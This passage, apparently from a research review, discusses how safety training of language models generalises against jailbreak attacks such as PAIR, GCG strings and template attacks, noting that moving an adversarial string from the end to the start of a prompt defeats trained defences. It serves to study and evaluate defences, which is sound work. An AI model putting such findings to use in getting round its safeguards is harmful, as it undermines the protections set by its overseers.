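The extra training used natural-language attacks, which may be why it helped against PAIR but not against GCG's strings of characters. Its effect also varied by subject. With template attacks, reaching a 50% success rate on the safety-trained model took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime. However, the 200 requests are split among six categories, so each has only a few dozen.

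A small change to an attack can defeat a network trained to resist the original. Howe and colleagues trained models against strings added at the end of a text, and no model reliably resisted the same kind of string at the beginning. Larger models kept most of their protection when the string was placed just before the end. Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks on images overlaid with coloured patterns, and their robustness extended to new shapes but not to new colours.

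Results carry over much better to new harmful requests than to new kinds of attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues repeated their tests on a second set of requests, and the models ranked in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.91. A robustness score therefore seems to describe how a network responds to one kind of attack, and an evaluator has to run other kinds to find out how the network responds to them.
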